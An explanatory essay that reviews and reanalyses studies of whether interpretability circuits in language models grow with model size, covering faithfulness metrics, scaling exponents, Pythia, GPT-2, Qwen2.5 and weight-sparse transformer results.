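# Experiments that could decide whether explanation size grows with neural network scale

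## Explanation size, faithfulness and scale

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to reverse-engineer trained neural networks by finding the parts of a model that produce some behaviour and working out what those parts compute. Much of the detailed work concerns small language models, and it is unclear how well it carries over to much larger ones. Part of the doubt is about length, since an explanation that fits on a page for a small model might be far longer for a large one. Existing measurements disagree about whether explanations grow or shrink as models get larger. Comparing these measurements requires a unit for the size of an explanation and a standard for when an explanation is good enough to measure.

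### A transformer as a graph

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer turns each input token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the information at each position separately. These components communicate through the residual stream, a running sum of vectors that each component reads from and adds its output to. The model uses the final state of the stream to compute a logit, or raw score, for every possible next token.

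Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the usual way of drawing a transformer's computation as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge means that one node reads what an earlier node wrote to the residual stream. For GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) gives 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, so 156 nodes, and 32,491 edges. There are so many edges because every node can read from all the earlier ones, and because the count treats each head's query, key and value inputs as separate edges. Researchers can also use single neurons or learned features as nodes, which gives a far bigger graph for the same model.

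A circuit is a part of this graph that someone claims is enough to produce one behaviour. The standard example is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) give models the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and score them by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In Pythia-160m, from a family of open models, they traced the behaviour to a short chain of attention heads. Induction heads, which respond to repeated patterns, feed the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name-mover heads towards the right name. The name-mover heads then copy that name to the end of the sentence.

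To test such a claim, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. They have three common ways of doing so:

- zero ablation sets a component's activation to zero;
- mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs;
- resampling ablation replaces it with the value it takes on a different input.

Tigges and colleagues use the last of these, with "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" as the other input. The right answer to that input is "John", so everything outside the circuit carries information that favours the wrong name for the original input. If the model still ranks "Mary" above "John", the circuit is responsible for the answer. Makou and colleagues note that the choice of ablation may change which circuit a researcher recovers for the same model and task.

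### Faithfulness as a number

"Still comes out ahead" is too loose a standard for measuring anything. The usual remedy is to place the circuit on a scale between the intact model and the corrupted one:

F = (circuit score − corrupted score) / (full-model score − corrupted score)

The full-model score is the intact model's score on normal prompts, and the corrupted score is its score on corrupted prompts. The circuit score is measured on normal prompts with everything outside the circuit ablated. In an invented example for IOI, the intact model scores 3.5 on normal prompts and −2.5 on corrupted prompts, because "John" now has the higher logit. The circuit alone scores 2.3. Then F = (2.3 + 2.5) / (3.5 + 2.5) = 4.8 / 6 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the difference between the corrupted and full-model scores.

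F can be above 1 or below 0. A circuit may score above 1, higher than the whole model, if it leaves out heads that push against the right answer, as Tigges and colleagues say the copy suppression heads do in the original IOI circuit. The IOI circuits for GPT-2 in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), each holding 5% of the edges, have faithfulness scores between −0.85 and 0.42 across different wordings of the task, so low that the circuits explain very little, whatever their size.

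### The size of an explanation

Explanation size is the number of units in the smallest explanation that reaches a stated faithfulness target. The unit must be stated too, because papers use different ones. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines a circuit as a set of nodes and the edges between them, whereas Tigges and colleagues select individual edges. They rank the edges by estimated importance and search for the shortest list from the top that keeps at least 80% of the full model's performance. Researchers can only approximate the smallest explanation, because there are too many subsets to check. GPT-2 Small, for example, has 32,491 edges, which form 2 to the power 32,491 different subsets.

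Many researchers fix the circuit's size instead, for example by keeping the top few percent of edges in every model. This is convenient for other purposes, but it can't show whether explanation size grows with scale, because the circuit then grows in proportion to the graph, whatever the model is doing. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) compares both definitions on the open model Qwen3-8B. Its main circuits hold 2.5% of the edges, and a second set consists of the smallest circuits with a faithfulness above 0.85. For some of the spelling tasks, the 2.5% circuits probably included edges that the task did not need.

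A definition of explanation size has to include the target as well as the unit, because the target can determine whether one model's circuit is smaller than another's. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* compares a normally trained GPT-2 Small with an adversarially trained one, whose training included inputs perturbed to cause errors. At a target of 85%, the two models' IOI circuits need the same number of edges, but at 90% and 95% the adversarially trained model needs substantially fewer.

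### The scaling exponent

With the unit and the target fixed, one can measure the explanation size S on models with different parameter counts N and fit the curve S = a·N^b. The constant a depends on the unit and the behaviour. The scaling exponent b gives the rate of growth and is the slope of the line on a plot with logarithmic axes. For two models, b = log(S₂/S₁) / log(N₂/N₁).

| Value of b | Example: S after a 100-fold increase in N | What it would mean |
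|---|---|---|
| below 0 | b = −0.5: a tenth as large | larger models have smaller explanations |
| 0 | unchanged | explanation size does not depend on scale |
| between 0 and 1 | b = 0.5: 10 times as large | explanations grow, but more slowly than models |
| 1 or more | b = 1: 100 times as large | explanations keep pace with models or outgrow them |

A network's weights, written out in bits, are a perfectly faithful description of it, though not an enlightening one, so the shortest faithful description cannot grow faster than the weights indefinitely. The limit is looser when explanation size is measured by counting edges, because the number of edges in the graph may grow faster than the number of parameters.

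A circuit can grow with the model while its share of the model's graph falls, because adding layers increases the number of edges faster than the number of parameters. If GPT-2 Small had twice as many layers and no other change, the parameters in its layers would double and its nodes would double to 312, but its edges would roughly quadruple to 134,245, since each new node can read from all the nodes before it. Suppose the IOI circuit has 1,000 edges in the original and 1,500 in the deeper model. The circuit has grown by half, which gives a scaling exponent b of about 0.58 (counting only the parameters in the layers), but its share of the graph has dropped from 3.1% to 1.1%. Even if the circuit doubled along with the parameters, with b = 1, its share would fall to 1.5%. A falling share is therefore compatible with an explanation that grows as fast as the model, so absolute counts are needed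 to interpret a claim that "circuits get sparser with scale".

### One behaviour or the whole model

Explanation size can be measured for one fixed behaviour, such as IOI, that is found in every model on the ladder, or for everything a model does, which includes more behaviours in a larger model.

Nearly all circuit research concerns single behaviours. The main objective of *Sparsify*, a research agenda by Sharkey (2024), is to explain whole networks in terms of units that an unsupervised method finds in their activity. Sharkey describes the original IOI work as a solid contribution, but one that approaches the network from a human perspective, with a task that people picked in advance.

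The exponent for a single behaviour can differ a good deal from the exponent for the whole model. Suppose every behaviour takes 500 edges to explain in a model of any size, so that b = 0 for each behaviour, and a model with ten times the parameters has five times as many behaviours. If their circuits do not overlap, the full explanation grows fivefold, which makes b about 0.7 for the whole model. Shared parts would lower that figure, and interactions between behaviours would raise it. A flat result for IOI would therefore be encouraging for IOI, but it would not show whether the explanation of a whole model grows with scale.

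### Why the size might rise, fall or stay put

One reason to expect the explanation of a single behaviour to grow with scale is that a larger model has room to spread the same computation over more parts. Makou and colleagues point out that many edges are individually dispensable because a computation can take redundant or compensating routes. In Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they repeatedly found circuits with different edges that did the same job, though they do not claim that redundancy increases with scale. Redundancy enlarges the smallest circuit when parts share the load. If ten heads each supply a tenth of the signal, for example, a circuit needs eight of them to reach a target of 80%. The smallest circuit omits a head that is only a complete backup for another, so backups add to explanation size only if the explanation must list everything that could contribute.

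Larger models may also use slightly more mechanisms for the same behaviour. Tigges and colleagues found duplicate-token heads, which detect repeated names, in the IOI circuits of the larger Pythia models they examined, but not in Pythia-160m's.

The same research also gives a reason to expect no change. Apart from such differences, the algorithm looked much alike from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and if the steps are the same, there is no obvious reason why larger models should need more heads. Induction, the continuation of a pattern that has already appeared in the text, may be such a case. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) attributes it to between 3 and 11 heads in dense models from 124 million to 1 billion parameters. Even with a constant number of heads, an explanation in finer units could still grow if the heads contain more weights in larger models.

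Superposition gives one reason to expect explanations to shrink as networks grow. Many researchers believe that a network with more features to represent than it has neurons stores them in overlapping groups of neurons, so that each neuron serves several unrelated purposes. A circuit for one behaviour then includes neurons that mostly do something else. A larger model with spare capacity could keep its computations separate, which would make each circuit smaller. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) offer some support in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers with most of the weights held at zero, and found that larger models achieved better combinations of capability and interpretability. But that training procedure pushes a model to separate its computations. Ordinary training doesn't, and a model might just as well use its extra capacity to represent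 more features.

A commenter on *Sparsify* suggested that a full explanation of a network's behaviour can hardly be much smaller than the network. A 10-terabyte model would then need a "model manual" of about 10 terabytes, or some ten million books the length of *Moby-Dick*. The commenter allowed that human concepts might compress this by a factor of 100, which leaves 100,000 such books. This saving lowers the curve's a but doesn't change b. If the manual is always a hundredth of the model's size, it still grows in proportion to the model, so b = 1.

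In *All of Lee Sharkey's Comments + Replies*, Sharkey called the 10-terabyte figure reasonable and raised the possibility that AI systems would do most of the reading. He also disputed comparing the manual's size with that of the network alone. In his view, researchers want to describe a network together with the data it processes, and he thinks of that combined object as scaling with the size of the network multiplied by the size of the dataset. A manual as large as the network could therefore still be a great compression of the combined object. Shortening the manual by making it less accurate would not show understanding, because training a smaller model also gives a shorter and less accurate description of what the large one does.

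### What is at stake for complete reverse engineering

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* argues for explanations at the most detailed level because they rest on fewer assumptions and could help with oversight and give early warning of unsafe behaviour. The company also calls this a very ambitious bet. How ambitious it is depends largely on the exponent relating explanation size to network scale. If the exponent is near zero for single behaviours, checking a large model for a particular mechanism may take about as much work as checking a small one. If it is near one for whole models, the work of complete reverse engineering grows roughly in proportion to scale, and people could not do it unaided.

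Researchers disagree about how much of a model an explanation must cover. Sharkey thinks it depends on the use. He suggested that auditing a model for deception might require explaining only 0.0001% of the network, while methods that must withstand further training might require explaining almost all of it. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers, one participant said that explanations of large models need to capture about 99% of performance. The participant reasoned that an explanation that captured less than 98% of GPT-4's performance, measured from a baseline of simple word statistics, would perform only as well as the older GPT-3.5, and so might miss whatever was new and possibly dangerous. The participant offered this as a rough calculation that still needed checking. Another replied that the gap between the two models probably lies in a few crucial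 places rather than in a uniform loss of a percent or so, but agreed that listing every feature of a model to rule out a deceptive one would require something like 99.9%.

This is a problem for any measurement on whole models. According to the same participant, GPT-2 Small already gets most of the way to GPT-4's performance when the baseline is a model with its components mean-ablated. An experimenter who used the same modest target for every model size could meet it each time by explaining only abilities that the smallest model already had. The exponent would then be near zero, and everything the larger models had gained would remain unexplained.

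## What measurements on existing language models show

At least four studies have counted the parts of a language model that a single behaviour depends on and compared the counts across model sizes, though three of them had another main purpose. The counts rise with model size in some comparisons and fall in others. None of the researchers fitted a scaling exponent, but their tables often contain enough data to calculate one.

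### Node counts in six Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues mainly wanted to know how circuits change during training. They took six Pythia models, with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and looked for circuits at the 154 checkpoints that Pythia's developers saved along the way. Besides IOI, they studied three behaviours:

- greater-than, or completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year;
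- subject-verb agreement, or following "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and not "is";
- gendered pronouns, or following "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he".

Tigges and colleagues found the circuits using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). The method estimates from gradients how much worse the model would do if a given edge carried information from the corrupted input, so it can score every edge without testing each one separately. They then counted the nodes in the smallest circuit that met their 80% target, averaged the counts over all checkpoints, and calculated the correlation with model size.

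Circuit size correlated positively with model size for all four behaviours: 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both indirect object identification (IOI) and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. For IOI, the smallest model's circuit had the fewest nodes and the largest model's had the most. Tigges and colleagues concluded that larger models use more heads of the same kind for the same function, and that their heads are not necessarily more specialised.

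With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the one for greater-than does. Its p-value is about 0.014, slightly above the 0.0125 threshold set by a standard correction for testing four behaviours. The four positive results are not independent, because they come from the same six models and anything peculiar about one model can affect all four. Pythia-2.8b is the most likely to have this effect, because it is twice the size of the next model and so has a lot of influence on a correlation with raw parameter counts. The many checkpoints don't help, since they add measurements of the same models but no new sizes.

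Tigges and colleagues also averaged over all checkpoints, including early ones where a model still does badly at the task. They note that circuits from those checkpoints are generally not meaningful. Pythia-70m never learns IOI, so the lowest point in the IOI comparison doesn't describe an IOI circuit. Without it, only five models remain, and their correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

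The way they measured size could itself produce some of the trend. Pythia-70m has 48 attention heads and 6 MLP blocks, so no circuit in it can contain more than 54 nodes, while the maximum in Pythia-410m is 408. The search also had an upper limit, because its starting range ran from a single edge to 5% of the model's edges. Based on the edge counts that Makou and colleagues give, that limit is about 66 edges in Pythia-70m and about 4,000 in Pythia-410m. If the search hit this limit in the small models, it stopped too early there and made the growth with size look steeper than it is. This could well have happened, because the circuits that Makou and colleagues found for another task took up more than 5% of the edges in three of five Pythia models.

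Even a strong correlation between node count and model size would not give the exponent. Counts that rose from 40 to 44 along the series could have the same correlation with size as counts that rose from 40 to 400, but only the larger increase would worry someone hoping to explain a large model. The study is weak evidence that the number of nodes goes up with model size, for behaviours whose algorithm stays much the same.

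### Edge counts for a copying task

Makou and colleagues studied five of the same six models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, to test whether a circuit depends on how common the words in the prompt are. In their main task, literal sequence copying, the model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and must produce the target.

Makou and colleagues found the circuits with ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which applies resampling ablation to one edge at a time and deletes the edge if the model's output changes by less than a set threshold. These small changes add up, so the finished circuit's output can differ greatly from the full model's. They measured this difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of predicted probabilities and is zero when they are identical. They tried 11 thresholds on each model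 and chose one that gave a good compromise between a small circuit and a low divergence.

The circuits are clearly more than noise. Each did better than 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and deleting a circuit reduced the model's accuracy to zero or almost zero.

| Model | Edges in the graph | Share kept | Edges kept | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 32.9% | 436 | 0.24 |
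| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 12.2% | 1,399 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 4.3% | 3,465 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 9.4% | 941 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 2.6% | 2,095 | 0.50 |

Makou and colleagues describe circuits as getting sparser with scale, and the share of the graph's edges that belong to the circuit does fall. The edge counts in the fourth column are the graph size multiplied by this share. These counts and the exponents that follow were calculated from the paper's published figures and do not appear in the paper.

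A straight line fitted to the five shares on logarithmic axes has a slope of about −0.66. The same fit to the edge counts gives b = 0.35. The two fits use the same circuits but differ because the graph grows with an exponent of about 1.0 over these models.

Both slopes are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the count's exponent runs from about −0.6 to 1.3, so explanations could shrink, stay the same size or grow faster than the model. Even the fall in the share is uncertain, with an interval from −1.4 to 0.1.

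The estimate also depends heavily on individual models. Leaving out Pythia-70m lowers b from 0.35 to −0.04, so all of the apparent growth comes from that model, which can't do the task properly. It gets between 30% and 67% of the prompts right, depending on how common the words are, while the other four models get at least 92.9%. Leaving out Pythia-1b instead raises b to 0.53.

Pythia-1b matters so much because it has fewer layers and heads than Pythia-410m, so its graph is only an eighth as large. Sorting the models by graph size also puts their circuits' edge counts in order: 436, 941, 1,399, and then the counts for the two models whose full graphs have 80,581 edges. On logarithmic axes, graph size accounts for 93% of the variation in the edge counts, and parameter count for only 30%. Circuits may grow with the number of pieces the experimenter divides the model into, and hardly at all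 with the number of parameters. Makou and colleagues say that five models are too few to separate the effect of scale from that of the graph's shape.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b. They have the same number of layers and heads, and so identical graphs, but the larger model's residual stream is twice as wide. Its circuit has 2,095 edges, compared with 3,465 for the smaller model, which gives b = −0.41. However, the larger model's circuit is also less faithful, with a divergence of 0.50 rather than 0.29 and an average accuracy of 88% rather than 96%, so the drop in edges isn't good evidence that explanations shrink. Pythia-1.4b's threshold was also looser, by one step on the list of 11. Makou and colleagues report that moving to a neighbouring threshold changes circuit size by a factor of about two to three, which is more than the gap between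 these two models, so the looser threshold could explain the whole difference.

The exponent is smaller between models that happened to have the same threshold. Edge counts rise from 436 in Pythia-70m to 941 in Pythia-1b (b = 0.29), and from 1,399 in Pythia-160m to 2,095 in Pythia-1.4b (b = 0.19). But using the same threshold per edge does not make the circuits equally faithful. In both pairs, the larger model's circuit has nearly double the divergence of the smaller one's. The faithfulness standard also gets looser as model size increases across the whole series. Holding the divergence at 0.24 would presumably have meant keeping more edges in the larger models, so the exponent of 0.35 may well be too low.

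Circuit size also depends on the prompts and the search method. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for the rarer words kept 3.2% of the edges (about 2,580), while circuits for the most common words kept 2.5% (about 2,010). EAP-IG needed more edges than ACDC in every model, and the ratio between them was largest in Pythia-1.4b.

### How many heads it takes to break a behaviour

Only one of the four studies, *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026), was designed to test the effect of scale. It challenges the common assumption that circuits become more spread out and harder to isolate as models grow. It compares three Pythia models with three from Qwen2.5, a newer open family. In Pythia, each attention head has its own query, key and value matrices. Qwen2.5 saves memory with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 heads in each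 layer but only 4 sets of keys and values.

Venkatesh measured how concentrated a circuit is by ablating heads, the most damaging first, until the model had lost 80% of its performance on the task. The tasks were IOI, induction on random repeated tokens, and factual recall, such as completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Factual recall had two versions, one with all the facts a given model could recall and one with only the facts every model in its family could recall.

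| Model | IOI | Induction | Recall, facts this model knows | Recall, facts the whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

At around 1.5 billion parameters, breaking induction takes 22 ablations in Pythia and 6 in Qwen2.5, while breaking recall of shared facts takes 50 in Pythia and 1 in Qwen2.5. Venkatesh attributes the difference to Qwen2.5's grouped-query attention, in which heads share keys and values, creating a bottleneck. But the two model families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and the factual recall tests used different prompt styles for each. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require models that differ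 only in whether they use it.

Comparisons within a model family avoid most of that problem. In these comparisons, size seems to matter for induction. Breaking induction takes 28 heads in Pythia-6.9B and 22 in Pythia-1.4B, and it takes 6 in the two larger Qwen2.5 models and 2 in the smallest. Pythia-160M doesn't count because it shows no working induction on this test. For IOI, the number of heads doesn't grow with model size in either family.

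For factual recall in Pythia, the measured trend depends heavily on which facts are tested. When each model is tested on the facts it knows, the count falls from 135 to 36 to 4 as the models get larger. The exponent between the smallest and largest models is about −0.93, which is almost inverse proportion to model size. On the 84 facts that all three models know, the count goes from 135 to 50 and back up to 93, and the exponent between the same two models is only −0.10. The larger models know more facts (357 for Pythia-6.9B against 91 for Pythia-160M), including harder ones, so most of the fall in the first comparison reflects a change in the test questions.

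Pythia-160M, the starting point, has 144 attention heads (12 layers of 12), and Venkatesh had to remove 135 of them, or 94%, before recall collapsed. We can't learn much about a circuit from a count so close to the maximum. It may only mean that this model stores these facts largely in its MLP blocks, which the experiment did not alter.

All these figures measure which heads a behaviour needs, which can be very different from how many parts would be enough to produce it. A head can be necessary for many behaviours without explaining how any of them works, and this may be true of the most important heads in the larger Qwen2.5 models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, the most important head for both IOI and factual recall is in the first layer, and ablating all the heads in that layer removes more than 90% of factual accuracy. Later layers build on the first layer's output, so damage to the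 first layer could ruin many behaviours at once. As a control for IOI, Venkatesh ablated a random head in a middle layer and found no harm. This shows that ablating just any head doesn't break the task, but not that the first-layer head has a special role in it.

Redundancy, by contrast, inflates the count, because breaking the behaviour requires removing the backup heads too. The 28 heads for induction in Pythia-6.9B may include many that the smallest sufficient circuit would not need. If larger models have more backups, the count could grow while explanation size stays constant.

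The results for Qwen2.5-0.5B are also inconsistent. Venkatesh's table lists one ablation for factual recall, the same as for the other two Qwen2.5 models, but a passage in the text gives eight. This matters for the paper's claim of a sudden transition between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, because a count of one at all three sizes shows no transition. The locations of the important heads support the claim better. Ablating the first layer's heads removes 36% of the smallest model's accuracy, compared with 97% and 93% for the other two.

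### Heads for closing parentheses

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) asked why language models make mistakes in closing parentheses. Each prompt is a short line of code, such as "print(str(501", which needs two closing parentheses. Other prompts need one, three or four. The team tested the four GPT-2 models, which range from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and three models with about 7 billion. All seven are nearly perfect when the prompt needs one or two parentheses, but most do worse when it needs three or four.

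Rai and colleagues also looked for circuits, as a baseline for their own method. They measured the effect of patching each attention head at each token position, ranked these head-position pairs by effect, and kept the fewest top-ranked pairs needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.9. Circuit size is the number of pairs kept, so a head kept at five positions counts five times. The circuit also includes every MLP block, but these aren't counted.

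| Model | One parenthesis | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | 1 | 1 | 1,264 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | 15 | 11 | 3,454 |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 18 | 4,902 | 6,748 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 10 | 8,179 | none |
| Llama2-7B | 9 | 24 | 50 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 31 | 23 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6 | 5 | 146 |

(GPT-2 XL has no entry for three parentheses because it never gets them right.)

With two parentheses, the number of units in the GPT-2 family rises from 1 to 8,179 while the number of parameters grows about twelvefold. That would imply an exponent of about 3.6, far larger than in any of the other studies. But the counts for the almost identical task with one parenthesis are 1, 15, 18 and 10, with no overall growth after GPT-2 Medium. Models several times larger than GPT-2 XL also handle two parentheses with 24 units or fewer.

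The large circuits grow roughly in proportion to the number of heads in the model. For two parentheses, the circuits contain 6.8 positions per head in both GPT-2 Large, which has 720 heads, and GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200. For three parentheses, they contain 8.8, 9.0 and 9.4 positions per head in GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large. The prompts are only about a dozen tokens long, so these circuits probably include more than half of all the positions where an attention head could act. The GPT-2 circuits therefore contain either a few dozen positions at most or a roughly constant fraction of the whole model.

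The search probably failed in the second group. If a ranking puts a single indispensable head near the bottom, the circuit will not reach the target until it includes nearly everything ranked above that head. GPT-2 Large may instead spread this computation over thousands of places when GPT-2 Medium needs 11, but it would then be strange for GPT-2 XL to spread it over exactly the same proportion. If the search did fail, the rise from 1,264 to 6,748 for three parentheses reflects little more than the increase in the number of heads from 144 to 720.

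For three parentheses, the counts in the three larger models are 5, 50 and 146, even though the models are the same size. CodeLlama-7B is Llama2-7B with further training on code, so the two have the same architecture and number of parameters, yet one circuit is ten times as large as the other. With that much variation at a single size, measuring one model per size can't establish a trend.

Rai and colleagues also counted the heads whose own output favours the right number of parentheses at least 70% of the time in at least one version of the task. In order of size, the GPT-2 models have 12, 12, 22 and 42 such heads, which gives an exponent of about 0.5 between the smallest and the largest. The 7-billion-parameter models have between 20 and 34. The rise is smoother than in the circuits, though a head can favour the right answer without the model depending on it. Rai and colleagues also improved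 the models' accuracy by amplifying the most reliable heads, and larger models generally needed fewer. With four parentheses, amplifying ten heads brought every model except GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium to nearly 100% accuracy.

### The four studies compared

All four studies include Pythia models, but their counts cannot be soundly pooled because no two studies use both the same unit and the same standard. None of them measures circuits made of learned features. Makou and colleagues consider it an open question whether feature-level circuits would vary between extractions as much as theirs did.

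| Study | Unit | Standard | Search method | Models | Direction as models grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Nodes (heads and MLP blocks) | 80% of task performance | EAP-IG | Pythia, 70M to 2.8B | Up for four behaviours, significant for one before correction |
| Makou and colleagues | Edges | Differs by model; KL divergence from 0.24 to 0.50 | ACDC | Pythia, 70M to 1.4B | Share down; count up (b about 0.35), but the interval includes zero |
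| Venkatesh | Heads ablated | 80% damage to the task | Ablation, most damaging heads first | Pythia, 160M to 6.9B; Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 7B | Induction up; IOI flat or down; recall depends on the facts chosen in Pythia and is flat in Qwen2.5 |
| Rai and colleagues | Heads at one token position, with all MLP blocks kept | Faithfulness of 0.9 | Ranking by activation patching | GPT-2, 124M to 1.5B; three models of about 7B | Two parentheses: steeply up within GPT-2, but small at 7B; one parenthesis: no clear trend |

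## A controlled test in models trained to have few connections

Pythia models of different sizes often differ in depth, width and number of heads all at once, so it is hard to tell which of them affects a circuit. Gao and colleagues came closer to a controlled test because they trained their own models and could change the width while keeping the number of layers fixed. Their main aim was to produce models whose circuits people could read, and the effect of model size on circuit size was one of several results.

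### Training with most weights at zero

A weight sets how strongly one unit of a network influences another, so a weight of zero means no connection. In an ordinary, or dense, model, almost every weight is nonzero. Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code and limited the number of nonzero weights. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with a dense model and tightened the limit over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

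Training models to have few connections is meant to counter superposition. A neuron with only a few connections can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream (the separate numbers in its vector), which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many channels. But a weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability.

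### Finding and counting the circuits

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested.

A node is a single neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a residual stream channel that a block reads from or writes to. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. These nodes are far smaller than those in most earlier circuit studies, which used whole attention heads and MLP blocks.

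To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues gave every node an on/off mask and trained the masks while keeping the model's weights fixed. Switching a node off replaces its activation with its average value (mean ablation). The training minimises the circuit's task loss plus a penalty for each node left on. They then adjusted the number of nodes until the loss was exactly 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The result depends heavily on the search settings, so they ran the search 256 times for each combination of model and task, tuning the settings as they went.

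The test measures explanation size as the geometric mean of the number of circuit edges across the 20 tasks. This keeps one huge circuit from dominating the result. For circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, whereas the ordinary average is 505.

Some of the circuits are tiny, such as the one for closing a string, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP block detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. The circuit's four main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so even here most of their connections lead outside the explanation.

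### Wider models with smaller circuits

The main comparison is between a sparse model and a dense model that predict their training data equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits have about a sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's.

Part of that gap may come from the way edges are counted. In a dense model, 50 neurons reading from 50 channels have 2,500 edges, because every pair is connected. If only one weight in eight were nonzero, the same 100 nodes would have about 312 edges. Real circuits are probably better connected than that, since pruning keeps nodes that work together. Still, a sparse model will tend to have fewer edges even when its circuits contain as many nodes.

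Wider sparse models predicted their training data better and had smaller circuits than narrower ones with the same number of layers and nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues suggest that a wider model can do more with the same number of connections because it has more places to put them.

The paper plots the results but does not give the value of each point or fit an exponent. The plot covers models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights. Its scale for total parameters runs from about 10 million to 1 billion, and its scale for circuit size is marked from 512 to 4,096 edges. If the number of edges fell eightfold as total parameters rose a hundredfold, b would be −0.45. Some of the spread in circuit size comes from differences in the number of nonzero weights, so the exponent for widening alone is probably closer to zero.

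A circuit with fewer edges may be no easier to explain if each node is harder to explain. To test one aspect of this, Gao and colleagues forced every node in a circuit to take only two values, so a reader would need to know only whether it was on or off. Circuits from wider models generally tolerated this restriction better, though the results were very noisy. The nodes in the smaller circuits therefore don't seem to be more complicated.

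Training the models for longer, on more data, improved their predictions but generally made their circuits larger, whereas increasing width made the circuits smaller. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so a comparison of finished models could mix the two effects.

Gao and colleagues did not manage to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they still call this a challenge in their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Even on optimistic assumptions, they expect circuits for complex behaviours in more capable models to be extremely large and complicated, because the circuits' nodes are so small.

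### Which kind of scale

Unlike dense models, these models gain no connections when they are widened, so they become sparser as they grow. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, each doubling of the width roughly quadruples the total number of parameters and cuts the nonzero share to about a quarter of its previous value.

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of nonzero weights while keeping total parameters constant. More nonzero weights made the models more capable and their circuits larger, whereas more total parameters made circuits smaller. Whether circuits grow with scale therefore depends on which parameters one counts, but in a dense model the two counts are practically the same.

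The closest equivalent to ordinary growth would be to increase the total number of weights and the number of nonzero weights together. A model with 0.9 million nonzero weights out of 29.7 million has the same density, 1 in 32, as one with 3.7 million out of 118.8 million or 14.8 million out of 475.1 million. All these sizes appear in the paper, but its comparisons change one factor at a time, so they don't show the net effect of increasing both. Gao and colleagues have released their sparse models and pruned circuits, so this comparison should take someone else fairly little work. A positive exponent at constant density would mean that the fall in circuit size depends on making models sparser as they grow.

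A second complication is that an edge takes more information to describe in a larger model. Picking out one weight among N takes about log₂ N bits, which is 20 bits for a million parameters and 30 for a billion. An edge count ignores this increase. The table applies this calculation to the total sizes given in the paper for models with 3.7 million nonzero weights. The last column shows how many edges in each model take as many bits to locate as 1,000 edges in the smallest model.

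| Total parameters | Share of weights that are nonzero | Bits to locate one weight | Edges for the same number of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 million | 1 in 2 | 22.8 | 1,000 |
| 29.7 million | 1 in 8 | 24.8 | 919 |
| 118.8 million | 1 in 32 | 26.8 | 851 |
| 475.1 million | 1 in 128 | 28.8 | 792 |
| 1,900.5 million | 1 in 512 | 30.8 | 740 |

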